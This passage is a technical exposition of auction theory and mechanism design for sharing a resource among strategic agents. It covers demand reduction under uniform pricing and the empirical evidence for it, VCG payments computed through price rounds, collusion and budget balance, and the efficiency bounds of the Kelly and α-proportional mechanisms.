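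- With probability ε/100, bidder 1 wins a second unit, which raises its profit by about v − b.
- With probability of about (100 − b)/100, it still wins only one unit and pays ε more for it.

The expected gain is (v − b)ε/100 and the expected cost is (100 − b)ε/100. Since v is at most 100, the gain never exceeds the cost, so bidder 1 should also bid zero for its second unit. In this equilibrium each bidder always gets one unit and pays nothing, whereas honest bidding would bring the seller 66.67 on average. Expected total value is 100 instead of 133.33, a loss of 25%.

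Honest bidding is also an equilibrium in this example, but only because the second unit is worth as much as the first. If it were worth even slightly less, honest bidding would no longer be an equilibrium, and the zero-revenue equilibrium would be the only one in which both bidders use the same strategy and never bid less when their values are higher.

The paper's inefficiency theorem covers bidders who value every unit equally up to a personal limit. Under a uniform price, an efficient equilibrium exists only under three conditions:

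- all bidders have the same limit;
- the supply is a whole number of times that limit;
- any two bidders with the same private information would place the same value on a small quantity.

A limit of half the supply per bidder satisfies the second condition. The two highest bidders take everything, and the third sets the price but buys nothing, so it has no reason to bid below its true value. With a limit of 40%, the third bidder gets the remaining 20% at a price set by its own bid, so it gains by bidding less.

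Dishonest bids can still produce an efficient outcome if they rank the bidders correctly for every unit. If all bidders shaded their bids in the same way on every unit, the units would still go to those who value them most. But a uniform price makes bidders shade more on later units, so a large bidder loses some units to smaller bidders who value them less. The efficient equilibrium at a price of 1 avoids this only because its curves were chosen with knowledge of all three valuations. When marginal values fall with quantity and bidders know only their own values, Ausubel and colleagues find that the equilibrium is generally inefficient.

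### Evidence from experiments

In *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2000) tested the theory at a sportscard show in Orlando in June 1998. They held 164 auctions, each with two bidders and two identical cards. Half used a uniform price, and half used a *Vickrey auction*, in which what a winner pays depends only on the other bidders' losing bids, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Each person bid in only one auction, and the experimenters paired bidders at random after collecting their bids.

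The table gives average bids for the two cards with a book value of about $70, and shares for all 164 auctions.

| | Vickrey | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|
| Second bid, Barry Sanders card (collectors) | $28.82 | $16.62 |
| Second bid, Cal Ripken card (dealers) | $41.77 | $30.60 |
| First bid, Barry Sanders card | $51.82 | $62.35 |
| First bid, Cal Ripken card | $49.60 | $62.67 |
| Bidders who bid the same for both cards | 27.4% | 14.0% |
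| Auctions in which each bidder won one card | 41.5% | 65.2% |

Second bids for the expensive cards were about $11 to $12 lower under the uniform price, as the theory predicts. For cards worth $3, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because so little was at stake. First bids were higher under the uniform price, which the theory does not explain. These higher first bids offset the lower second bids, and List and Lucking-Reiley found no significant difference in revenue between the two formats.

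The experimenters could not measure the loss of value directly because they did not know what the cards were worth to the bidders, but they could show that the payment rule changed who got the cards. When they later ran similar auctions with more bidders, demand reduction on the second card became much smaller and harder to detect (Reiley, List and Engelbrecht-Wiggans, 2004, *Demand reduction in a multi-unit auctions with varying numbers of bidders*).

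Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions*, avoided the problem of unknown values by assigning them. Each student bid for two units of equal value against three or five computer rivals, each of which bid its assigned value for one unit. All values were drawn uniformly from $0 to $7.50. In the sealed-bid auction, the best strategy was to bid full value for the first unit and zero for the second. With three rivals, a student who bid full value for both units earned about a third less than possible.

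Over the last 12 auctions, 61.4% of second bids were more than five cents below value, compared with 11.8% of first bids. In an ascending version of the Vickrey auction, 21.2% of second bids were that low. But only 8 of the 44 students in the sealed-bid auctions played close to the best strategy. Another 15 reduced their second bids by too little, 6 bid almost honestly for both units, and 15 regularly bid more than the first unit was worth to them. Revenue was therefore almost $1 per auction higher than the theory predicted.

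Students came much closer to the theory in an ascending auction that showed when rivals dropped out. They won both units in only 1.7% of these auctions, compared with 15.3% of the sealed-bid ones. Kagel and Levin explain why with an example in which values lie between 0 and 100. A bidder values each of two units at 90, and only one rival remains when the price reaches 50. If the bidder now gives up its second unit, it wins the first for 50 and earns 40 for certain. If it keeps bidding on both, it earns an average of 40 if the rival drops out before 90 (20 on each unit, at an average price of 70), and nothing if the rival stays past 90.

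When the experimenters hid the drop-outs, behavior in the ascending auction again resembled that in sealed-bid auctions. The rising price alone did not lead students to hold back. Dual decomposition also lets agents learn about one another's demand between rounds, so they may discover demand reduction faster in an iterative scheme than in a direct one. Kagel and Levin did not test this with human rivals, and computers that always bid their true values cannot help keep the price low.

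### Evidence from spectrum and electricity markets

Governments often sell radio spectrum in ascending auctions where similar licenses end up at similar prices. Ausubel and colleagues describe a German auction of ten blocks in October 1999. It lasted two rounds, one to propose a split and one to accept it, and the two main bidders got five blocks each.

Failing to reduce demand can be expensive. In Germany's auction of third-generation mobile licenses in August 2000, Deutsche Telekom kept bidding for three blocks for about 40 rounds after it could probably have ended the auction by settling for two. It won two anyway and paid about $2 billion more for them. Three months later, nearly the same companies took part in a similar auction in Austria. All but one reduced their demand at the first opportunity, and the auction ended at prices only 15% above the low starting prices.

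These cases suggest that companies understand the incentive and learn from mistakes, but outsiders don't know what the licenses were worth to them. Electricity markets provide better evidence because economists can estimate a power plant's costs from its fuel use and fuel prices. The bidders in these markets are sellers, so the equivalent of demand reduction is asking for more than cost on the last units sold, which raises the price of all the others. Catherine Wolfram found evidence of such bids in the daily auction for England and Wales in *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction*.

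*Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) compares companies' actual bids in the Texas balancing market with the bids that would have been most profitable. This market handles the 2–5% of the state's electricity that companies have not already scheduled, and it sets a uniform price every 15 minutes. The study covers one early-evening interval on weekdays from September 2001 to January 2003, excluding times when congested power lines split the market.

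A company that produces more power than it has already promised to customers under contract is a net seller and wants a high price, while one that produces less is a net buyer and wants a low price. These contracts are secret, so the economists inferred them from the bids, assuming only that a company bids above its cost when selling and below it when buying.

Companies with a lot at stake bid close to the profit-maximizing benchmark. Small companies asked for such steep price increases that they sold little power even when selling more would have been profitable. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, could not explain this behavior by the cost of adjusting output, transmission limits or collusion. Hortaçsu and Puller think a skilled trading operation would cost a small company more than it would earn. The small companies'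 bids also caused more waste than the large companies' use of market power.

A center can lose more than it would in equilibrium, because some agents exploit a uniform price skillfully while others respond to it badly and lose money themselves. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) found that companies in the Texas electricity market differed widely in how far their bids departed from equilibrium, and that these departures raised the cost of producing electricity.

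### How an observer can recognize demand reduction

A demand curve alone is not enough to identify demand reduction, because an honest agent with a different valuation could submit the same curve. A price near zero may mean that agents are understating their demand or that the resource is plentiful. Even an equal split after two rounds of bidding doesn't show whether the bidders had an agreement or each concluded separately that competing further would cost more than it gained.

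An observer who knows the valuations or costs can check whether the gap between marginal value and bid grows with the amount an agent buys. Without that knowledge, the observer can look for trades between agents after the allocation. In the equilibrium with a price of 2, agent 1's marginal value is 4.67 and agent 3's is 3.33, so both would gain if agent 1 bought a little from agent 3 at 4 per unit. If every agent had reported honestly, they would have no reason to trade. But agents who expect to trade later may change their reports.

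Observers can also check whether an agent's requests change when only its incentives change. List and Lucking-Reiley did this by varying the payment rule. Varying the number of rivals also works, as long as it doesn't affect what the resource is worth to the agent. Under Ausubel and colleagues' formula, adding a fourth agent with the same kind of valuation to the example would raise each of the first three agents' requests from half to two thirds of its honest demand at every price. An honest agent's requests at each price would stay the same.

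## How to charge so that truthful reporting is optimal

Agents understate their demand under dual pricing because taking one more unit raises the price of all their other units. The higher price does not hurt the group as a whole, since the center receives the extra money. The center can remove the incentive to understate by charging each agent only for the loss its use causes the other agents.

### Groves and VCG payments

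Let r_j be the valuation that agent j reports in a direct mechanism. The center finds the division x that maximizes the sum of the reported valuations and charges

payment of agent i = h_i − Σ over j ≠ i of r_j(x_j).

The sum covers every agent except i, and h_i can be any amount that agent i's report does not affect. Economists call payments of this form *Groves payments*, after Theodore Groves.

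Groves payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Agent i's payoff is

v_i(x_i) + Σ over j ≠ i of r_j(x_j) − h_i.

Since agent i cannot change h_i, it wants the division that maximizes its own true value plus the others' reported values. The center picks the division that maximizes agent i's reported value plus the others' reported values. If agent i reports truthfully, these two sums are the same, so agent i cannot do better by lying. This holds whether or not the others report truthfully. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, presents the argument in roughly this form and credits the original proof to Groves and Loeb.

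The simplest choice, h_i = 0, is expensive because the center pays each agent the total value that the others receive. In the three-agent example, the payments are 34, 52 and 66, so the center pays 152 in total to allocate computing time worth 76.

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment* sets h_i to the highest total value the others could have reached if agent i had not taken part. Each agent then pays the value the others lose because it takes part. Without agent 1, agents 2 and 3 would get 7 and 5 units, worth 49 in total. With agent 1, they get 4 and 2 units, worth 34, so agent 1 pays 15. For a single indivisible item, the rule reduces to the second-price auction.

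| | Amount | Dual-price payment | VCG payment | VCG payment per unit | Payoff with VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 24 | 15 | 2.5 | 27 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 48 | 34 | | 42 |

Each agent's payoff equals what its presence adds to total value. For agent 1 this is 76 − 49 = 27. This payoff can't be negative, because the center could always give an agent nothing, so no truthful agent loses by taking part.

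Agent 1's best lie under dual pricing was to report a_1 = 7.75. If it tells the same lie under VCG payments, it receives 4.5 units and pays 9.56, for a payoff of 25.31, compared with 27 if it reports truthfully.

### The area under the residual price curve

The center can also read VCG payments from dual prices, as Tanaka and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4. At each amount x that agent i might hold, its residual price curve λ_i(x) is also the rate at which the others lose value if they have to give up a little more. Adding up these losses as agent i's amount grows from zero to x_i gives

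VCG payment of agent i = ∫ λ_i(x) dx, from x = 0 to x_i.

Agent 1's curve is 1 + x/2, and its integral from 0 to 6 is 6 + 9 = 15, as before. Under VCG, agent 1 in effect pays a rate of 1 for its first bit of computing time and a rate of 4 for its last. Dual pricing charges the final rate of 4 on every unit. The VCG payment is the area under the curve, and the dual-price payment is the area of the rectangle whose top right corner touches the end of the curve. If the curve is a straight line with slope s, the difference is a triangle of area s·x_i²/2, which is 9, 4 and 1 for the three agents.

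The formula also gives what agent 1 pays for each quantity under each rule. With VCG payments, x units cost x + x²/4, so the marginal price is 1 + x/2. Agent 1 buys until this equals its marginal value of 10 − x, which happens at the efficient quantity of 6 units. Under dual pricing, x units cost x + x²/2, so the marginal price is 1 + x and agent 1 stops at 4.5 units.

The same integral works with several resources. In the earlier variant with only 9 units of storage, agent 1 uses 5.5 units of computing time and the same amount of storage, at a combined price of 4.5 per unit. As agent 1's amount grows from zero, the combined price starts at 1 and rises by half a unit per unit taken. After 4 units, the storage limit begins to bind on agent 2, and the price rises twice as fast. The charge is the area under this price curve, about 13.6, while dual pricing would charge 24.75.

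### Computing the payments with price rounds

The center does not need complete valuations to calculate these payments. Tanaka and colleagues give a procedure, their Algorithm 1, that uses dual decomposition throughout:

1. The center announces the whole procedure, including the number of rounds and the payment rule.
2. The center and all the agents run the price update for n rounds.
3. For each agent in turn, the center repeats the n rounds with that agent left out.
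4. The center adjusts each result to the nearest division that exactly uses up the capacity, and tells the agents the results.
5. Each agent reports what its amount in each of these divisions is worth to it.
6. The center carries out the division from step 2 and charges each agent the others' total reported value in the run without that agent, minus their total reported value in the full run.

If every run continues until the price settles and all agents are truthful, the three-agent example gives these results:

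| Run | Final price | Amounts | Reported values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 | 6, 4, 2 | 42, 24, 10 | 76 |
| Without agent 1 | 1 | –, 7, 5 | –, 31.5, 17.5 | 49 |
| Without agent 2 | 2 | 8, –, 4 | 48, –, 16 | 64 |
| Without agent 3 | 3 | 7, 5, – | 45.5, 27.5, – | 73 |

Agent 2's payment, for example, is 64 − (42 + 10) = 12. Its own reported values do not enter this calculation and affect only what agents 1 and 3 pay.

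Step 5 requires agents to disclose more than dual pricing does. Each agent must state a money value for three different amounts and answer price questions in three runs. In their earlier paper, Tanaka and colleagues have agents report a value in every round so that the center can also compute the bounds it needs to decide when to stop.

### Stopping after a finite number of rounds

The proof that Groves payments make truthful reporting optimal assumes that the center finds the best division. Dual decomposition usually only approaches that division, so after any fixed number of rounds an agent might still gain a little by lying. Tanaka and colleagues therefore define a weaker property for a sequence of mechanisms, one for each number of rounds n. The sequence is *asymptotically incentive compatible* if, for every ε > 0, there is some number of rounds beyond which no agent can gain more than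 ε by deviating while the others follow the procedure.

Algorithm 1 has this property if valuations are strictly concave. To see why, suppose the others are truthful. Apart from h_i, agent i's payoff is the total value of the division that the center carries out. No behavior can push that total above the best possible value, so

agent i's gain from lying ≤ best total value − total value if everyone is truthful.

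In the earlier case, the center stops after three rounds and scales the requests to fit. If everyone is truthful, the resulting division is worth 75.92, so with VCG payments no agent can gain more than 0.08 by lying. Under dual prices, agent 1 could gain about 13.

The bound also requires the final division to be feasible even if one agent misbehaves, so the center adjusts the results in step 4. In some problems the center can't make this adjustment. For example, Tanaka and colleagues consider robots that must agree on a meeting point, where one robot might stay put and let the rest come to it. In this case, the center charges every robot a large penalty if their positions do not converge as fast as honest play would guarantee.

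To use the result, a center chooses an acceptable ε and works out how many rounds guarantee that ε for every valuation the agents might have. This number of rounds can be large, since dual decomposition may converge slowly.

### Why truth is best only if the others are truthful

Groves payments achieve DSIC in a direct mechanism, but generally only EPIC in an iterative one. Tanaka and colleagues show this limit with an example in which two agents must settle on a single number z. The first agent's cost is (z − 1)² and the second's is (z − 2)², and each also pays the other's reported cost. Suppose the second agent answers the price questions as if its cost were (z − 3)² but reports its true cost at the end.

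If the first agent is truthful, the process settles at z = 2. Its own cost is 1 and it pays the second agent's reported cost of 0, so its total is 1. If it answers as if its own cost were z², the process settles at z = 1.5. Its own cost is then 0.25 and it pays 0.25, so its total falls to 0.5.

This could not happen in a direct mechanism, because the center would use one report from the second agent for both the decision and the payment. Here the second agent's answers move z away from the value where its reported cost is lowest, and the first agent profits by moving it back. If the center knew that every cost has the form (z − θ)², it could detect the inconsistency, since a cost of (z − 3)² would be 1 at z = 2, not 0. If the center doesn't know the form of the costs, an agent can still react to the others' earlier answers undetected, as bidder 2 did in the auction example.

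### No other efficient payment rule is truthful

The *Green–Laffont theorem*, proved by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, states that if agents may have any valuation, a direct mechanism that is both efficient and DSIC must use Groves payments. No simpler payment rule can therefore give a direct mechanism both properties.

Holmström showed that the conclusion still holds if the center knows much more about the valuations. It is enough that the set of possible valuations is convex, meaning that if two valuations are possible, so is any weighted average of them. The set of all concave valuations is convex, and so is the set of valuations a·x − x²/2 with a anywhere between two limits.

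With one resource, a short argument shows why. Fix the reports of agents 2 and 3. By the taxation principle, a truthful mechanism offers agent 1 a menu on which x units cost some amount p(x). If a_1 can be any number in a range, each amount x in a corresponding range is efficient for some value of a_1. At that amount, efficiency requires agent 1's marginal value to equal λ_1(x). For agent 1 to choose that amount from the menu, its marginal value must also equal p′(x), the cost of a little more. Hence

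p′(x) = λ_1(x) for every x in the range,

and the payment must be the area under the residual price curve plus a constant. This sketch assumes a smooth menu, which Holmström's proof does not need.

Dual pricing sets p(x) = λ_1(x)·x, whose slope is λ_1(x) + λ_1′(x)·x. The slope should be λ_1(x), which holds only where the residual price curve is flat. So if agents can affect the price and their valuations can vary smoothly, no uniform dual price can be both efficient and truthful.

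Gaps in the set of possible valuations change this conclusion. Suppose agents 2 and 3 are as before, and the center knows that a_1 is either 4 or 10. Under dual pricing, if a_1 is 10 and agent 1 reports 4, it gets 2 units at a price of 2, for a payoff of 14. Reporting truthfully gives it 18, so it has no reason to lie. If a_1 is 4, agent 1 would lose money by reporting 10.

The center could charge agent 1 more than the VCG payments of 3 for 2 units and 15 for 6 units. If it charged 6 and 29 instead, agent 1 would still do best by reporting truthfully in both cases. But if every number from 4 to 10 were possible, a center that charged 6 for 2 units could charge at most 18 for 6 units. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the efficient mechanism that raises the most revenue for general sets of valuations, including sets with gaps.

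Tanaka and colleagues extend the Green–Laffont theorem to iterative mechanisms. They prove that an efficient iterative mechanism is EPIC only if it charges Groves payments for all behavior that some truthful agent could show. For behavior that no truthful agent could show, it must charge at least as much, so the center may add fines. They use this result to explain why dual pricing fails.

Their proof assumes that an agent's cost could be any quadratic function of the entire decision. This is a strong assumption for a shared resource, because it includes agents that care how much the others receive. The menu argument does not need this assumption. Dobzinski showed that truthful agents also face menus in iterative EPIC mechanisms, so with one resource the slope of the menu must again be λ_1(x).

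### Who does the computing

With N agents, Algorithm 1 solves N + 1 allocation problems instead of one. This is manageable for three teams, but a center with 1,000 agents would have to run the price process 1,001 times whenever it divided the resource.

Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, ask whether the agents could do this work themselves. The danger is that agent i might obstruct the search for a solution to the problem without agent i, because the better that solution is for the others, the more agent i pays. If no one found a solution better for the others than what they get with agent i included, agent i would pay nothing.

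They propose three safeguards. The center can exclude agent i from any computation that affects the problem without agent i. It can restrict agents to answering questions about their own valuations, and check that each agent's answers fit a single valuation. It can also give the same work to two agents, redo the work itself if their results differ, and punish whoever departed from the instructions.

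Dual decomposition fits these safeguards well because agents answer only questions about their own demand, the center updates the prices, and agent i takes no part in the run that excludes it. If the center saves time by starting that run from the final price of the full run, and the number of rounds is limited, agent i can influence its own payment because its requests helped determine the starting price.

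Agents also have no stake in some of the work. In the run without agent 2, agent 1's answers don't affect what it gets or pays, so it has no reason to lie but also no reason to make an effort. Parkes and Shneidman assume that indifferent agents follow instructions. They acknowledge a tension in this, because the computing must use enough resources to be worth sharing out but few enough that agents will do it for nothing.

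With a single resource and concave valuations, the center can use the integral formula to avoid the extra runs. It raises the price slowly from zero and records every answer until demand falls to capacity. In the three-agent example, agents 2 and 3 together ask for 12, 10, 8 and 6 units at prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so each step leaves 2 more units for agent 1. Charging agent 1 the average price of each step for these units gives a payment of 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 2.5 + 2 × 3.5 = 15. The same answers give payments of 12 and 7 for the other two agents. If demand is not a straight line, the price steps have to be small.

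This method uses one run instead of four, and no agent reports a value. It is still EPIC if the center checks each agent's answers for consistency, because every set of answers then amounts to reporting some valuation in a direct VCG mechanism. Parkes and Shneidman point to ascending auctions for bundles of goods that reach VCG payments in a similar way.

*M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) is a procedure for larger problems with many separate decisions, such as scheduling meetings, where the only central party is a bank that collects payments. It is *faithful*, which means no agent gains by deviating in what it reports, computes or passes on, provided the others follow the procedure. In scheduling tests, agents could reuse earlier work for up to 87% of the computation needed to solve the problems that leave one agent out.

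The savings depend on how closely the agents' problems are connected. In unstructured problems, reuse fell from almost 100% when few agents affected each other to around 20% when most did. A single resource that everyone shares connects all the agents, so it probably resembles the less favorable case.

### Revenue, unequal prices and collusion

Agents do not report honestly under dual pricing. In the equilibrium where each can misstate only its number a_i, the center collects 24 and total value is 75.56. Switching to VCG payments would raise the center's revenue to 34 and total value to 76. If all agents were honest under both rules, the switch would instead cut revenue from 48 to 34.

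This improvement would lower the three agents' payoffs from 28.44, 16 and 7.11 to 27, 12 and 3, so they all have a reason to oppose it. The center would gain money and better information, because the full run ends at the honest dual price of 4. The center can use this to decide whether to add capacity, even though it no longer charges that price on every unit.

Agents may also object to unequal unit prices, because the largest user pays 2.5 per unit and the smallest pays 3.5. The prices differ because the first units agent 1 takes deprive the others of little value, but an administrator may find this hard to defend to a small team. Teams also lose a single public price that shows what more computing time would cost them.

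The discount for size gives agents a reason to combine. If agents 1 and 3 sent one joint report and split the units themselves, they would still get 8 units between them. Together they would pay 8, the amount agent 2 loses by getting 4 units instead of 8, whereas they pay a total of 22 when they report separately. Dual pricing with honest reports would charge them 32 either way.

Agents can collude even if the center forbids joint reports. Suppose agent 3 agrees to ask for nothing. Agent 1 then gets 7 units for a payment of 4.5, and its payoff rises from 27 to 41, while agent 3 loses only 3. Any side payment between 3 and 14 leaves both better off. The center's revenue falls from 34 to 9, and total value falls to 73. DSIC does not prevent this because it covers only agents who choose their reports separately.

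### Why the center cannot simply return the money

VCG payments for a shared resource never require outside money, since every agent pays zero or more. A company that charges its own departments can keep the revenue. But if the agents own the resource together, they lose whatever they pay to an outside party. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) look for mechanisms with smaller payments for cases like this. In some of the problems that Petcu and colleagues tested, payments to the bank were as much as 35% of the total value. In the three-agent example, the share is 45%.

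Giving each agent a third of the revenue back, an obvious remedy, would make truthful reporting no longer optimal. Agent 1 would get back a third of its own payment, so extra units would seem cheaper to it than they are. It would also receive a third of what agents 2 and 3 pay, and its report affects those payments. It would do best by overstating its demand to get 6.86 units instead of 6, which would raise its payoff by about 0.64.

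A refund keeps truthful reporting optimal only if the agent's own report does not affect it, because the refund is then part of h_i. For example, the center could give each agent a third of the revenue it would have collected without that agent. Removing each of the three agents in turn would give revenues of 1, 4 and 9, so the refunds would total about 4.67 out of 34. Petcu and colleagues expect schemes like this to reduce the loss. Full balance is not always possible, and Tanaka and colleagues note that there may be no mechanism that is efficient, incentive compatible, individually rational and budget-balanced at once.

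### When the center cannot find the best division

Algorithm 1 can make the incentive to lie as small as the center likes because more rounds bring it closer to the best division. With indivisible jobs, finding the best division may take too long, so the center may have to use a faster method that sometimes misses it. Nisan and Ronen (2011) prove in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that with such methods, VCG payments usually no longer make truthful reporting optimal. In auctions of bundles of items, this happens with essentially every reasonable approximation method.

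In the earlier example with two jobs, agent A needs all 12 units for a job worth 60, and agent B needs 8 units for a job worth 48. Suppose the center accepts jobs in order of reported value per unit. B's job is worth 6 per unit and A's is worth 5, so if both agents report truthfully, the center runs B's job and A's no longer fits. A gets nothing and pays nothing. If A claims its job is worth 73, it moves ahead of B, gets all 12 units, and pays the 48 that B loses. Overstating the value raises A's true payoff from 0 to 60 − 48 = 12.

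A gains 12 by lying, which is exactly the gap between the best total of 60 and the 48 that the center's method reached. The bound on gains from lying therefore still holds, but the center cannot shrink it by running the method longer. In this case the lie even improves the outcome.

Nisan and Ronen's remedy lets agents suggest improvements to the result of the center's method. In the example, A could report its true value and point out that running its job instead of B's would raise the total from 48 to 60. A would then get the same payoff of 12 without lying.

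### Agents that want to harm others

All these results assume that agents care only about their own payoffs. Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks with Self-interested Agents*, study agents that also want to reduce the payoffs of others. Under VCG payments, they can do this easily, because an agent's reports in the run without agent 1 affect only agent 1's payment. If agent 3 reports a value of 47.5 instead of 17.5 in that run, agent 1 pays 45 for units worth 42 to it, and agent 3's payoff stays the same.

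Agent 1 would do better to stay out. Zhong and Angeli prove that in their setting, if agents can use different false valuations in different runs, this incentive to stay out leaves only one participant in every pure-strategy equilibrium. That agent alone determines the outcome.

The center checks each agent's reports for consistency across runs. In every round, each agent reports its marginal value along with its choice. The center charges an agent a penalty if its reports could not all come from a single concave valuation. It also penalizes an agent whose reported value rises between two runs by more than its marginal value allows.

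In the three-agent example, agents 2 and 3 each get 3 more units when agent 1 is absent, and each has a marginal value of 4 at its original amount. With a concave valuation, 3 more units add at most 12 for each agent, so the two can claim to lose at most 24 from agent 1's presence. Agent 1's payment can therefore rise from 15 to at most 24, the amount dual pricing would charge. Even then, agent 1 has a payoff of 18. Zhong and Angeli prove a similar limit in general, so joining is worthwhile up to a small error.

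Zhong and Angeli tested the scheme in a simulation of four electric vehicles that coordinate their charging. As one vehicle tried harder to harm the rest, its own payoff fell faster than theirs. In their proofs, they assume that agents put their own payoffs first, avoid anything that might trigger the check, and choose their false valuations before the first round. They leave open what happens if agents watch their neighbors and change their false valuations from round to round.

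## How to get good outcomes from strategic agents with simple bids

VCG payments make honesty optimal, but agents have to disclose much of their valuations and pay different prices per unit. A center can instead accept that agents will bid strategically and choose a form of bid that limits the harm this does. When the three agents could submit any demand curves, the center's revenue could be anywhere from 0 to almost 48. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, conclude that a center limited to a single price may get better results if it gives bidders less freedom.

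### The Kelly mechanism

Frank Kelly proposed the best-known mechanism of this kind in 1997. Each agent sends one number, θ_i, and the center runs dual pricing as if the agent's valuation were θ_i·log x. The marginal value is then θ_i/x, so at price λ the agent buys θ_i/λ units and pays θ_i, which means the bid is the amount of money the agent spends. The price is the sum of the bids divided by the capacity, and each agent gets a share of the resource proportional to its bid.

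If the three agents take the price as given, they bid 24, 16 and 8. The price is then 4 and the division is efficient. But an agent that adds money to its bid also raises the price. With a capacity of 1, an agent that holds a share x_i gets only (1 − x_i)/λ for each extra unit of money, instead of 1/λ. It stops adding money when

v_i′(x_i)(1 − x_i) = λ.

For a capacity of C, the term in brackets becomes 1 − x_i/C. An agent with a small share of the resource therefore hardly shades its bid, while an agent with half of it stops raising its bid when its marginal value is still twice the price.

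Johari and colleagues present a proof by Hajek and Gopalakrishnan that exactly one equilibrium exists when at least two agents compete. The equilibrium maximizes a sum of modified valuations, whose marginal values are v_i′(x)(1 − x). A lone bidder has no best bid, because it could always bid a smaller positive amount and still win everything.

In the three-agent example, the equilibrium bids are about 13.9, 10.6 and 6.9. The agents get 5.31, 4.05 and 2.64 units at a price of 2.62. Total value is 75.55 out of 76, and the center collects 31.4.

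### Why the loss is at most a quarter

The loss can be larger when agents differ more. Suppose two agents share one unit of a resource, and each unit is worth 1 to the first agent and 1/2 to the second. The first should get everything, for a total value of 1. In equilibrium, 1 − x_1 = (1 − x_2)/2, so the shares x_1 and x_2 are 2/3 and 1/3, and the total value is 5/6. If many tiny agents with a value of 1/2 replace the second agent, they barely shade their bids, and the price rises to 1/2. The first agent then gets only half the resource, and the total value falls to 3/4.

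Johari and colleagues prove that no example is worse than this. Caragiannis and colleagues use a short version of the argument for a larger family of mechanisms. Let g_i be agent i's marginal value at equilibrium, and let g be the largest of these. Because valuations are concave, the total value at equilibrium is at least Σ g_i·x_i, and moving to the best division adds at most g − Σ g_i·x_i. The equilibrium therefore achieves at least the fraction Σ g_i·x_i / g of the best total.

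Now let x be the share of the agent with the largest marginal value. Its marginal value is λ/(1 − x), and every other agent with a positive share has a marginal value of at least λ. The fraction is therefore at least

x + (1 − x)²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

Johari and colleagues show that the bound also holds in a network if agents bid separately for each link. If each agent instead makes one combined bid for its whole route, an equilibrium may not exist, as Yang and Hajek (2006) note in *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation*.

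The guarantee is weaker when the center can supply more of the resource at a rising cost. If the marginal cost curve is convex, the equilibrium achieves at least 4√2 − 5, or about 66%, of the best surplus.

### A better guarantee with the same single price

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that no other mechanism with one-number bids and a single price can beat 3/4 if an agent's payoff is always a concave function of its bid and, at every price, an agent can obtain any amount by choosing a suitable bid.

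Caragiannis and colleagues do better by giving up the first condition. In their *α-proportional mechanism*, the center replaces the logarithm with

θ_i·x^(1−α)/(1 − α), for some α between 0 and 1,

and again charges the dual price. With a capacity of 1, agents receive shares proportional to θ_i^(1/α), and the price is

λ = (Σ θ_j^(1/α))^α.

As α approaches 1, the mechanism becomes Kelly's.

The residual price curve explains why a smaller α helps. Under these substitute valuations, a 1% rise in the price reduces each agent's request by about 1/α percent. At α = 0.25, that is about 4%. This flattens each agent's residual price curve, so holding back gains it less. If the others' bids are fixed and they would accept a share of 1 − x at price λ(x), then λ(x) is proportional to (1 − x)^(−α). Setting the agent's marginal value equal to λ + λ′·x, as before, gives

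v_i′(x_i) = λ·(1 + α·x_i/(1 − x_i)).

The second term in the bracket is the shading, and α scales it down directly. The table applies this condition to the three-agent example.

| | Price | Amounts | Total value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (Kelly) | 2.62 | 5.31, 4.05, 2.64 | 75.55 | 31.4 |
| α = 0.25 | 3.52 | 5.69, 4.04, 2.28 | 75.91 | 42.2 |
| Honest dual pricing | 4 | 6, 4, 2 | 76 | 48 |

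Repeating the argument for the 3/4 bound with the new condition shows that the equilibrium always achieves at least

(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²

of the best total. This is 3/4 at α = 1, 8/9 at α = 0.25 and about 94% at α = 0.1. The bound is tight. At α = 0.25, the worst case is one agent with a value of 1 facing a crowd with values of 2/3. The single agent gets 2/3 of the resource, and the total is 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9.

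Johari and Tsitsiklis used the same pricing formula, apart from a rescaling of the bids, as an example in 2009, but only for α of 1 or more. Their bound for that range simplifies to the same expression, which falls to 5/9 at α = 4. The improvement comes from extending the formula to values of α below 1, which their concavity condition excluded.

The center also collects most of the revenue that VCG payments would bring. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it collects at least 1/(1 + α) of the VCG revenue if there are two agents or all valuations are straight lines. In the three-agent example with α = 0.25, it collects more than the VCG total of 34.

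### Why α should not be too small

At α = 0 the mechanism becomes a first-price auction in which the highest bidders share the resource equally, and the guarantee disappears. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with n agents who each need only 1/n of the resource and value that share at 1. In one equilibrium, two agents bid 1 and the rest bid 0, so the two winners get half each. The total value is then 2, while the best possible total is n, which is n/2 times as much.

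This is an equilibrium only if each winner pays its whole bid. If the bid is a price per unit, as in the rest of the family, a third agent could match it, get a third of the resource for 1/3, and gain 2/3. But the guarantee also fails with a price per unit. Suppose two agents value their share at 3 and the rest value theirs at 2. If those two bid 6 per unit and the rest bid 0, no agent can gain by changing its bid. The total value is then 6, while the best possible total is 2n + 2.

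The losing agents need only a small share of the resource, but they cannot buy one in a first-price auction because they would have to match the top bid and pay for an equal share. With any positive α, an agent can get a small share by bidding somewhat less than the others.

A positive α can still make the division very sensitive to small differences in bids. At α = 0.1, an agent that bids 10% more than another gets 2.6 times as much. At α = 0.01, it gets almost 14,000 times as much. An equilibrium guarantee does not cover agents that miss their best bid by a few percent.

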